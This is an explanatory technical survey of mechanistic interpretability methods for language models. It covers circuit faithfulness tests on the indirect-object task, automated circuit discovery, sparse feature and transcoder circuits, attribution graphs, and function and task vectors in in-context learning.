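To test a circuit $C$, Wang and colleagues replace the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference after this replacement and $F(M)$ the average logit difference for the full model. A circuit is faithful if the two are close. Here they differ by 0.46, so the circuit retains 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

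A faithful circuit can still omit much of what the model uses. If a model has two separate circuits and either one is enough, a researcher who finds only the first will measure perfect faithfulness. Completeness is the requirement that the circuit and the model stay similar when the same heads $K$ are missing from both. For every set $K$ within $C$,

$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

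should be small. In the example with two circuits, removing the first one leaves $C$ with nothing while the model carries on with the second, and the gap is large.

There are too many sets of heads to test them all. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups, the gaps were small, but a search for bad cases found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several groups in ways the researchers could not interpret. They also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup, negative and fuzzy heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but it was much less complete when they removed random sets or whole groups.

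The third requirement, minimality, is that every head in the circuit matters. For each head $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which

$$\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$$

is large. Removing other heads first is necessary because their help may hide the contribution of $v$. With the other three S-inhibition heads gone, for example, removing 8.10 lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. For the backup head 11.9, the best reported case is a drop from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the full model's value. That just meets the standard Wang and colleagues report, and shows how little some of the heads contribute.

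### How much the score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test with small changes. The 87% comes from ablating whole heads, replacing them with averages, and distinguishing between token positions. But Wang and colleagues described a circuit of specific connections, or edges, so ablating the edges outside it should test their hypothesis better. Ablating edges gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did. Ablating at every token position gave lower scores. Using activations from a single three-name sentence instead of averages also lowered scores, although this difference was not statistically significant when ablating edges.

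The percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after calculating percentages. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2, averaging first gives 2.5 for both, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores for the same circuit when the percentages were calculated first.

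Some of these choices change what the experiment tests. Replacing outputs with their averages over three-name sentences keeps the information that the next word should be a name, so the experiment tests only how the model picks the right name. Setting the outputs to zero would remove that information too, and the circuit would then also need the parts that make the model output a name. Miller and colleagues therefore argue that a set of prompts does not define a task until the researcher has also specified the ablation.

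A researcher can test whether a circuit is enough for a behaviour by running the clean prompt and corrupting everything outside the circuit, or by running the corrupted prompt and restoring the clean activations inside it. The second test is less strict because the restored activations can also affect the answer through connections outside the circuit, which the test doesn't block.

### Circuits for a task and for a single prompt

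The circuit matches the full model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts. For some groups of prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference on them was close to zero.

A circuit for a whole task may combine parts that the model never uses together, because researchers select the parts by their average effect over many prompts. If a model used head A for half of the sentences and head B for the other half, both would show a moderate average effect and enter the circuit, though no sentence uses both. Researchers can avoid this by tracing a circuit for one prompt, as they do in attribution graphs, where the nodes are features. Such a circuit may include parts that respond only to that prompt's particular names or wording, so it is evidence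 about the task only if similar circuits turn up for other prompts.

### Finding circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues found the attention heads in their circuit by hand, which takes a lot of work. In principle, a program can do this by testing every edge, or connection between two components. Any component can pass information to any later one, and each head has separate query, key and value inputs, so GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges at this level of detail.

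ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts at the output and works back through the graph. At each edge, it replaces the value being passed with the value from a corrupted prompt. Only the component at the end of that edge receives the change. ACDC then measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved, and keeps the edge if they have moved by more than a set threshold. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, so the circuit's size depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses.

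Testing edges one by one is slow in a large model. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Let $m$ be the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference, and let $e$ and $e'$ be the values on an edge in the clean and corrupted runs. The effect of patching the edge is $m(e') - m(e)$. The gradient $\nabla_e m$ gives the slope of $m$ at the clean value, and following that slope to $e'$ gives the estimate

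$$m(e') - m(e) \approx (e' - e) \cdot \nabla_e m(e)$$

This estimate would be exact if $m$ were linear, but models contain many functions that flatten out. Suppose an edge carries a single number, and $m$ equals that number up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. If the clean value is 3 and the corrupted value is 0, patching lowers $m$ from 1 to 0. But the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero and the edge appears useless.

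Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope over $n$ points between the clean and corrupted states:

$$m(e') - m(e) \approx (e' - e) \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_k$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient at the $k$-th point. In the example, the slopes at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 are 1, 0 and 0. Their average is one third, and multiplying by −3 gives −1, the correct effect. More points give a better estimate but need more computation. The result is still one score per edge, so a researcher has to run the highest-scoring edges together to find out whether they form a faithful circuit.

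Researchers don't know the correct circuit in a real language model, so they check whether such methods find the right edges by using tiny transformers whose weights they have compiled from a known program. Miller and colleagues re-examined two of these, one of which calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". In that model, an edge from the input to the attention head carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt has no effect, but setting it to zero breaks the model. The original evaluation of ACDC and two other methods counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, but all three methods searched by swapping in values from other prompts, so they seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and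 to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly in both models.

### A ladder of claims

Researchers who say that a model solves a task with a circuit may be making any of several claims, and each claim needs a different kind of test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Some subgraph causes the behaviour | Disable everything else and measure faithfulness |
| The subgraph is small | Count its nodes and edges, and check that each one matters |
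| It recurs across examples of the task | Trace circuits for separate prompts and measure their overlap (consistency) |
| It belongs to this task | Remove it and compare the damage to this task and to others (specificity) |
| It is the only one | Search for different subgraphs that are equally faithful |
| It works as a readable algorithm | Change an intermediate value and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts |

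A circuit's faithfulness means little unless the circuit is also small, because the whole model is a subgraph of itself and is perfectly faithful. How small a circuit looks depends on what one counts. The 26 heads in the GPT-2 small circuit are 18% of the model's heads, but only 1.1% of the pairs of a head and a token position, and neither figure includes the MLP blocks.

The claims also don't follow from one another in order, and some of Wang and colleagues' best evidence is for the last one. If the model discards repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it choose "John" more often. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence raised how often it ranked "John" above "Mary" from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John in the same place left the rate at 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The experiment with inverted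 position signals is harder to explain without the circuit.

The evidence for the fourth and fifth claims is much weaker. Most of the name movers and their backups also help predict repeated sequences of random tokens, so these heads are not specific to this task. The 13-head circuit shows that more than one set of heads can pass the faithfulness test, though in this case one set contains the other. An automatic search may miss a true alternative. If a model has two interchangeable routes and the search removes the first, the second becomes essential, and the search returns only the second as the circuit.

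The idea that a stored task selects a circuit depends most on the fourth claim, because if two tasks used the same subgraph, there would be no second circuit to select.

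## Circuits built from features

When the nodes of a circuit are features, each node, unlike an attention head, comes with a description of what it encodes. Researchers who build circuits this way have to choose how to measure the connection between two features, and they have to account for the part of each activation that the features don't capture.

### Sparse feature circuits

One approach leaves the model unchanged and uses SAEs to rewrite its activations. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) does this for the residual stream and for the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. Each activation is written as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error vector, which contains everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. The sum equals the original activation exactly, so the model behaves as before. Every latent and every error vector at every token position is a node.

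Marks and colleagues find the important nodes by estimating the effect of patching each one, using integrated gradients with ten points, and keeping those whose estimated effect is above a threshold. They score edges similarly, by estimating how far a change in the earlier node would move the output through the later one.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested its method on subject-verb agreement, in sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees", which should continue with "have". About 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B, two small language models, accounted for most of the preference for the correct verb. With neurons as nodes, it took around 1,500 and 50,000 to account for half of it. This comparison overstates the advantage of features, because the feature circuits also include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector and can hold much more information than one neuron.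 Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged the feature circuits. The scores also cover only the later two thirds of each circuit, because the early layers respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

Marks and colleagues chose smaller circuits to interpret, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. In both models, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect where the clause "that the teacher sees" ends, and the models use them to carry the subject's number to that point. These smaller circuits account for only about a fifth of the models' performance.

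Interpretable nodes can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. The classifier generalized better after they removed the features that a person judged irrelevant to the task.

### Transcoders

The connections in such a circuit hold only for the prompts used to measure them. An SAE latent usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so its effect on a later latent depends on the rest of the input. A researcher might find that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one prompt, without learning whether English surnames would do the same.

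Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, address this by replacing the MLP block itself. An SAE reconstructs its own input, but a transcoder receives the input of an MLP block and learns to predict the block's output. It otherwise has the same form as an SAE, so each of its features has an encoder vector $e$, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector $d$, which it writes to the residual stream. If feature $i$ is in an earlier layer than feature $j$, its direct contribution to $j$ at the same position is

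$$a_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The activity $a_i$ depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the trained weights. If the dot product is 0.5, feature $i$ contributes 1.5 on a prompt where its activity is 3 and nothing where it is inactive. When a contribution passes through an attention head, the head first multiplies the vector by its $W_{OV}$ matrix and its attention weight.

Researchers can use the fixed part of this formula to see what a feature responds to before they look at example texts. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated the direct effect of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which come mostly from Polish surnames. Transcoder features also seem as easy to interpret as SAE latents. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder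 features and 38 of 50 SAE latents.

Fixed weights can mislead, however. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) found large weights between features that are never active together. Such weights are hard to avoid when millions of features share one residual stream, but they have no effect on what the model does. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removes many of these, but it can also hide real connections in which one feature keeps another switched off.

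### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This makes circuits shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features activating one another, while the cross-layer transcoder put all the Copenhagen features in layer 1. But if the original model does build up the signal over several layers, the shorter graph doesn't show this.

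When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP block of an 18-layer research model with its cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To study one prompt, researchers add the transcoder's errors on that prompt back into the transcoder-based model and freeze the attention weights $a_{ij}$ and the normalization scales at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

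With everything else frozen, features affect one another linearly, and researchers can draw the computation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the output logits. The input to feature $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges,

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen heads. As an invented example, let a "Texas" feature have activity 4 and weight 0.5, and a "say a capital" feature activity 3 and weight 1. They contribute 2 and 3. If an error node contributes −1, the total is 4.

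Error nodes have no incoming edges, so nothing in the graph explains that −1. Sometimes this leaves little of the graph to interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so they could not find out what had activated the refusal features.

A full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth. The researchers then group similar features by hand, so the published diagrams depend partly on their judgment.

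### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

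In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, a word that does not occur in the prompt. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of some capital. Together with the Texas features, these promote "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside these steps.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave an answer that was not a capital. They found the features for California by running a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

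The last result is the hardest to explain by memorization alone, since a stored link between Dallas and Austin could not produce Sacramento. It shows that the later steps can use whichever state they receive, but not how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. The measured effects on other features are weaker evidence because the method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so some of these effects agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's answer.

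"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Broader tests suggest that graphs are more reliable over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues ranked pairs of features by their influence in the graphs and by the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. When they applied the same perturbation to the original model and its linear stand-in, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged considerably over the following layers.

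### Why a head reads one position

Because attention patterns are frozen, attribution graphs also don't show why heads attend to particular words. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and its graph shows information travelling from the first "Sally" to the output. The heads presumably attended to that word because of something like the induction circuit, but the graph includes only the resulting attention pattern.

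The same gap would appear with "When Mary and John went to the store". The S-inhibition heads work by changing the queries of the name mover heads, so a graph with frozen attention would show the model copying "Mary" but not why it didn't copy "John". Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this gap made their graphs essentially useless. The gap also matters for stored tasks, because a task representation could act mainly by changing which positions later heads attend to.

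Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover this step. Queries and keys are both linear in the residual stream, so a head's score for a pair of positions, before softmax, is $x_q W_{QK} x_k^\top$, where $x_q$ is the vector at the position doing the reading and $x_k$ is the vector at the position it might read. Replacing each vector with its SAE features gives

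$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, (d_i W_{QK} d_j^\top) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activities of the features at the two positions, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their directions. Each term measures how much one pair of features draws the head's attention. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for one head, and researchers inspect the largest.

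Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried a given edge. In earlier graphs, an edge could span many layers, and the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers spanned. Kamath and colleagues therefore place SAE features in the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and they can calculate each head's share. However, edges through MLP blocks are then no longer linear, so the method loses the main advantage of transcoders.

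In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that copied the name were responding partly to a feature that represents names of aunts and uncles and was active on "Sally". When the researchers removed this feature from the keys of 3 to 10% of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to the right option because of "correct answer" features on that option, and moving those features to another option changed the model's answer. The researchers could not trace in detail how the model had worked out which answer was correct because of error nodes.

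In another case, knowing which heads carry an edge reveals a difference that a graph adding all heads together would miss. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers depend on features at the word "banana", and those features do not clearly explain the difference. But the information travels through different heads, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it does not. Replacing yellow with red in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

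The method explains attention scores but not the attention weights that softmax computes from them. Each position's weight also depends on the scores of the other positions, so a head may attend to one word mainly because the others scored low, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses another method to split scores into contributions from features and also measures how much of a score remains unexplained.

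### Are learned features necessary?

SAEs and transcoders take a lot of compute to train, reconstruct activations imperfectly, and may learn different features each time they are trained. Researchers would need them less if circuits built from ordinary neurons were equally small. The results on subject-verb agreement seemed to rule this out, but Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that earlier studies used the wrong neurons.

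Those studies treated the coordinates of an MLP block's output vector as neurons, but each coordinate mixes contributions from all the block's hidden neurons. The nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which encourages meaningful distinctions to align with single neurons during training. Nothing similar encourages them to align with the output coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the hidden neurons instead made circuits for subject-verb agreement about 100 times smaller.

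Arora and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap by estimating effects differently. Integrated gradients can be inaccurate in deep models, so the researchers froze the model's nonlinear parts while calculating gradients, similar to the method used to build attribution graphs. About 200 hidden neurons then reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed almost all of it. SAE circuits were about the same size. Neuron circuits also have no reconstruction errors, because the neurons are part of the original model.

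Circuits built from neurons are not necessarily as easy to understand as circuits built from features. For the Dallas question, the method selected 257 neurons, from which Arora and colleagues picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Picking neurons by their descriptions probably made the match look closer than it is, and one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston. The interventions are better evidence, since changing five of the six groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

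These results show that learned features are not needed to find a small circuit for at least one grammatical task. Whether they make circuits more readable is less clear. Raters in a study by Marks and colleagues found SAE features much easier to interpret than neurons, but the study used a very small model and the broader definition of a neuron. Ameisen and colleagues also found that transcoders did better than neurons, but Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen's team had first discarded all weakly active neurons. Arora and colleagues' own method freezes attention while tracing, so replacing features with neurons does not explain why a head reads one position rather than another.

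In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead of the method of analysis. They trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned the models down to the parts needed for simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining neurons and residual stream coordinates often matched recognizable concepts, and the connections between them were few enough to follow.

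Researchers can read such a circuit without a dictionary, which suggests that learned features are needed partly because of how ordinary models are trained. However, sparser weights made the models less capable, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. A model trained normally may also solve the same task differently.

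### Which nodes to use

Researchers need both features and circuits to explain a behaviour, whichever nodes they choose. The 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit explained little until Arora and colleagues worked out what some of them encode. Similarly, finding a "Texas" feature does not explain the answer "Austin" without the connections from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from "Texas" to "Austin". Researchers still disagree about which units to use as nodes and which level of description explains more.

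The choice of unit can determine whether two tasks appear to share a circuit. If the same heads carry different features for two tasks, the tasks share a circuit of heads but not one of features. Very fine features can also make one mechanism look like many. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Judged by its features alone, the model would seem to have several ways of producing the same word, but these may differ only in how the transcoder divides up the contexts.

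## Localized task representations

A language model that receives "hot: cold, big: small, clean:" will usually continue with "dirty". Researchers call this ability in-context learning, which here means performing a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's weights. The term has a broader meaning in the work on induction heads. The prompt never mentions opposites, and the final colon is the same token whatever the task is. The model predicts the next word from its vector at that colon, so attention heads must bring some information about the examples there.

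Researchers have found small sets of activations that carry information about the task, and they describe these representations as localized. "Localized" can mean that only a few attention heads write the representation, that it takes effect at only a few layers, that it is present at a single token position, or that it occupies only a few dimensions of activation space. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others. For example, a whole residual-stream vector copied from one position is localized by position, but it contains the outputs of every earlier head there and may use thousands of dimensions. A few heads could also write the same task information at every position in the prompt.

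### How to extract a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry the task. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate a task $t$, keeping only those it answers correctly. For each head $h$, average its output at the last token. Call this average $\bar a_h^t$.
2. Make uninformative prompts by shuffling the answers, as in "hot: small, big: cold, clean:".
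3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, but replace the output of one head with its average from step 1. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

$$\text{effect}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_h := \bar a_h^t) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

4. Repeat this for every head, average the effects over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest averages. Call this set $\mathcal{A}$.
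5. Add up the average outputs of these heads for one task. The sum is the function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^t$$

6. Add $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, such as "clean:" with no examples, and check whether the model performs the task.

Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B. They added the vector about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French.

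| Model | Added vector | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J | Average residual-stream vector | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J | Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | Function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The test left out queries that the model gets wrong even with ten real examples, so 57.5% means that the vector restored a little over half of what GPT-J can do with examples. The last column is the harder test because shuffled examples still show what kind of answer to give, which is probably why GPT-J got 39% right on them without the vector. On 34 further tasks, accuracy with the vector but no examples was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B.

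The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', with a test word in place of x, GPT-J produced the correct antonym 0.3% of the time on its own and 67.7% of the time with the antonym vector added.

Todd and colleagues showed that function vectors do more than raise the logits of likely answers. When they applied the model's final matrix directly to the vectors, the capitals vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", the antonym vector gave words such as "negate" and "counterpart", and the translation vector gave nonsense. They then built new vectors to match the 100 top-ranked words for each task. These were less accurate than the originals, scoring 4.8% compared with 48.2% on antonyms and 58.1% compared with 83.2% on capitals. The original vectors also had much less effect when added in late layers, where a vector that acted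 directly on the logits should still work.

Some function vectors can be combined. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the last country and another is to name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues added the vectors for these two tasks and subtracted the vector for copying the first country. The resulting vector made GPT-J name the capital of the last country with 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for the vector extracted from examples of that task and 32% for prompting with the examples themselves. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where accuracy was 6%, compared with 45% for prompting with examples.

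One set of heads served all these tasks, but the procedure makes that result more likely. Step 4 averages over tasks, so it selects heads that matter for many tasks and can miss a head that matters a lot for only one.

### Task vectors

At about the same time, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model handles such a prompt in two stages. It first compresses the examples $S$ into a vector $\theta(S)$, and then applies that vector to the query $x$:

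$$T([S, x]) \approx f(x;\, \theta(S))$$

Here $T$ is the model's output for the full prompt, and $f$ is its output for the query alone with $\theta(S)$ inserted.

Their example is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which the model should complete with "Yellow". They replace "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", and save the residual-stream vector at the last arrow after some layer $L$. They then run the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrite the arrow's vector at layer $L$ with the saved one. The saved vector can't contain the answer for corn because it comes from a prompt that doesn't mention corn, and the second prompt has no examples for the later layers to attend to.

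The researchers tried different layers on separate test data and kept the best one, which was always an intermediate layer. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure preserved about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models reached with examples. The query alone gave 10 to 20%. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses this comparison to define when a model has formed a task vector. Inserting the vector must work clearly better than giving no examples and nearly as well as giving the examples.

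The later layers might still use the examples when they can attend to them. Hendel and colleagues tested this by giving the model examples of one task and inserting the vector for another. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list and the vector came from picking the first, the model picked the first 78% of the time. With examples of the past tense and a vector for "-ing" forms, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The inserted vector replaces everything the last position has gathered up to that layer, so these results suggest that the later layers do little to recover the original task from the examples.

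Hendel and colleagues localize the task to a position and a layer, without identifying the heads responsible. Todd and colleagues localize it to particular heads and leave out everything else at that position. The methods also insert the vector differently. Adding an average residual-stream vector to GPT-J gave only 9.5% accuracy on prompts without examples, although overwriting worked well in a group of models that included GPT-J. Adding leaves the old contents in place, which may explain part of the gap, but the tasks and layers also differed.

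### Recognizing a task and learning it

To label film reviews as positive or negative, a model has to identify those two words as the possible answers and choose the right one for each review. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, call the first task recognition and the second task learning, and look for separate attention heads that perform them.

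Every word in the vocabulary has an output direction, and the dot product of the final vector with that direction is the word's logit. The directions for the possible labels span a small subspace, with two dimensions if there are two labels. A head's recognition score is the length of the part of its output $a$ that lies in this subspace. Its learning score is the amount by which it favours the correct label over the others, divided by the recognition score:

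$$\text{recognition} = \lVert \text{Proj}(a) \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{average of } a \cdot (u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{other}})}{\lVert \text{Proj}(a) \rVert}$$

As an invented example, suppose the correct label has direction (1, 0, 0) and the other label has direction (0, 1, 0). A head that writes (3, 3, 1) has a recognition score of $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$, but its learning score is 0 because it raises both labels equally. A head that writes (1, −1, 4) has a recognition score of 1.4 and a learning score of 1.4, which is the highest learning score possible in this example.

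Yang and colleagues tested seven classification datasets, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Removing the 3% of heads with the highest recognition scores reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top learning heads reduced accuracy by about 30%, but the share of valid labels by only about 10%. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts, leaving only the labels to learn from, removing the learning heads made hardly any difference.

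Some of this result follows from how the researchers chose the heads. A head scores high on recognition if its output promotes the label words, so removing such heads should make those words less likely. When the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", removing the original recognition heads had little effect, so other heads presumably promoted the new labels. The recognition heads seem more closely tied to particular kinds of answer than the name "task recognition" suggests.

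Recognition heads and learning heads contribute different information to a task representation. Vectors built from recognition heads restored most of the lost accuracy in classification without examples, where the model's main error was failing to give a valid label. Vectors from learning heads worked better when the task was to write a positive or negative film review. Successful transfer in a classification task may therefore show only that the vector carries the set of possible answers.

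### How the examples combine

A function vector from a prompt with five examples depends on all five. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, asked how much each one contributes. They blocked the last token's attention to every example except one and extracted a function vector $v_i$ from what remained. They then fitted the full vector as a weighted sum,

$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

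with one weight for each place in the prompt, shared across many prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, with three to ten examples, the sum explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average. Inserting it into prompts without examples also recovered most of the full vector's effect.

A sum is less surprising than it may seem, because an attention head's output is already a weighted sum over the positions it reads. But the architecture does not guarantee that fixed weights will work across different prompts, or that each example will contribute in much the same way when the others are hidden.

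The weights mostly favoured later examples, except when some examples were ambiguous. If the task is to capitalize a word, "table: Table" identifies the task, but "Paris: Paris" could equally be an example of copying. The heads that write the function vector attended more to the unambiguous examples. This preference disappeared when Wang and colleagues replaced the keys of ambiguous examples with keys from unambiguous ones, and it grew stronger when the examples could attend to one another. So a small set of heads may write the task representation, but which examples they attend to depends on what other heads have already computed at other positions.

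### Heads that cause a task and heads that represent it

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that a relation's function vector changes with the prompt format. They tested seven relations, such as antonym and cause and effect, in open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language, and English multiple-choice questions. In four models, function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. This is evidence against the view that a function vector encodes the idea of an antonym, because such a vector should stay much the same in both formats.

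The researchers then scored each head differently, by comparing its outputs on every pair of prompts and measuring whether the outputs were more alike when the prompts shared a relation, whatever their format. They called the summed output of the highest-scoring heads a concept vector. In Llama 3.1 70B, none of the top 20 heads for concept vectors was among the top 20 for function vectors, and only 6 of the top 100 were shared. In smaller models, the two rankings overlap more further down. Llama 3.1 8B shared 28 of its top 100, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

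To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, so that either task could apply to the query. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of 2%. A function vector from English antonym prompts raised this by 56 percentage points. But a function vector from French antonym prompts mainly promoted the beginnings of French antonyms, and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The concept vectors from these three formats raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points.

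However, concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They could strengthen a task already in the prompt but could not introduce one. The heads that encode the relation most consistently are therefore not the ones that make the model perform it. Patching between formats still identified the same function-vector heads, so this result does not seem to come from patching within only one format. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect a relation that the function-vector heads then act on, or may belong to a separate backup circuit, but they did not test either idea.

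This also limits what the earlier success across contexts shows. When Todd and colleagues tested their vectors on 20 other templates, accuracy on prompts without examples was 40.0%, compared with 6.2% for the unaided model. But those templates varied the labels and separators around the words, which is a smaller change than switching to multiple choice. Opiełka and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Davidson and colleagues in which different ways of prompting produced different causal representations of a task, so examples and written instructions may produce different vectors.

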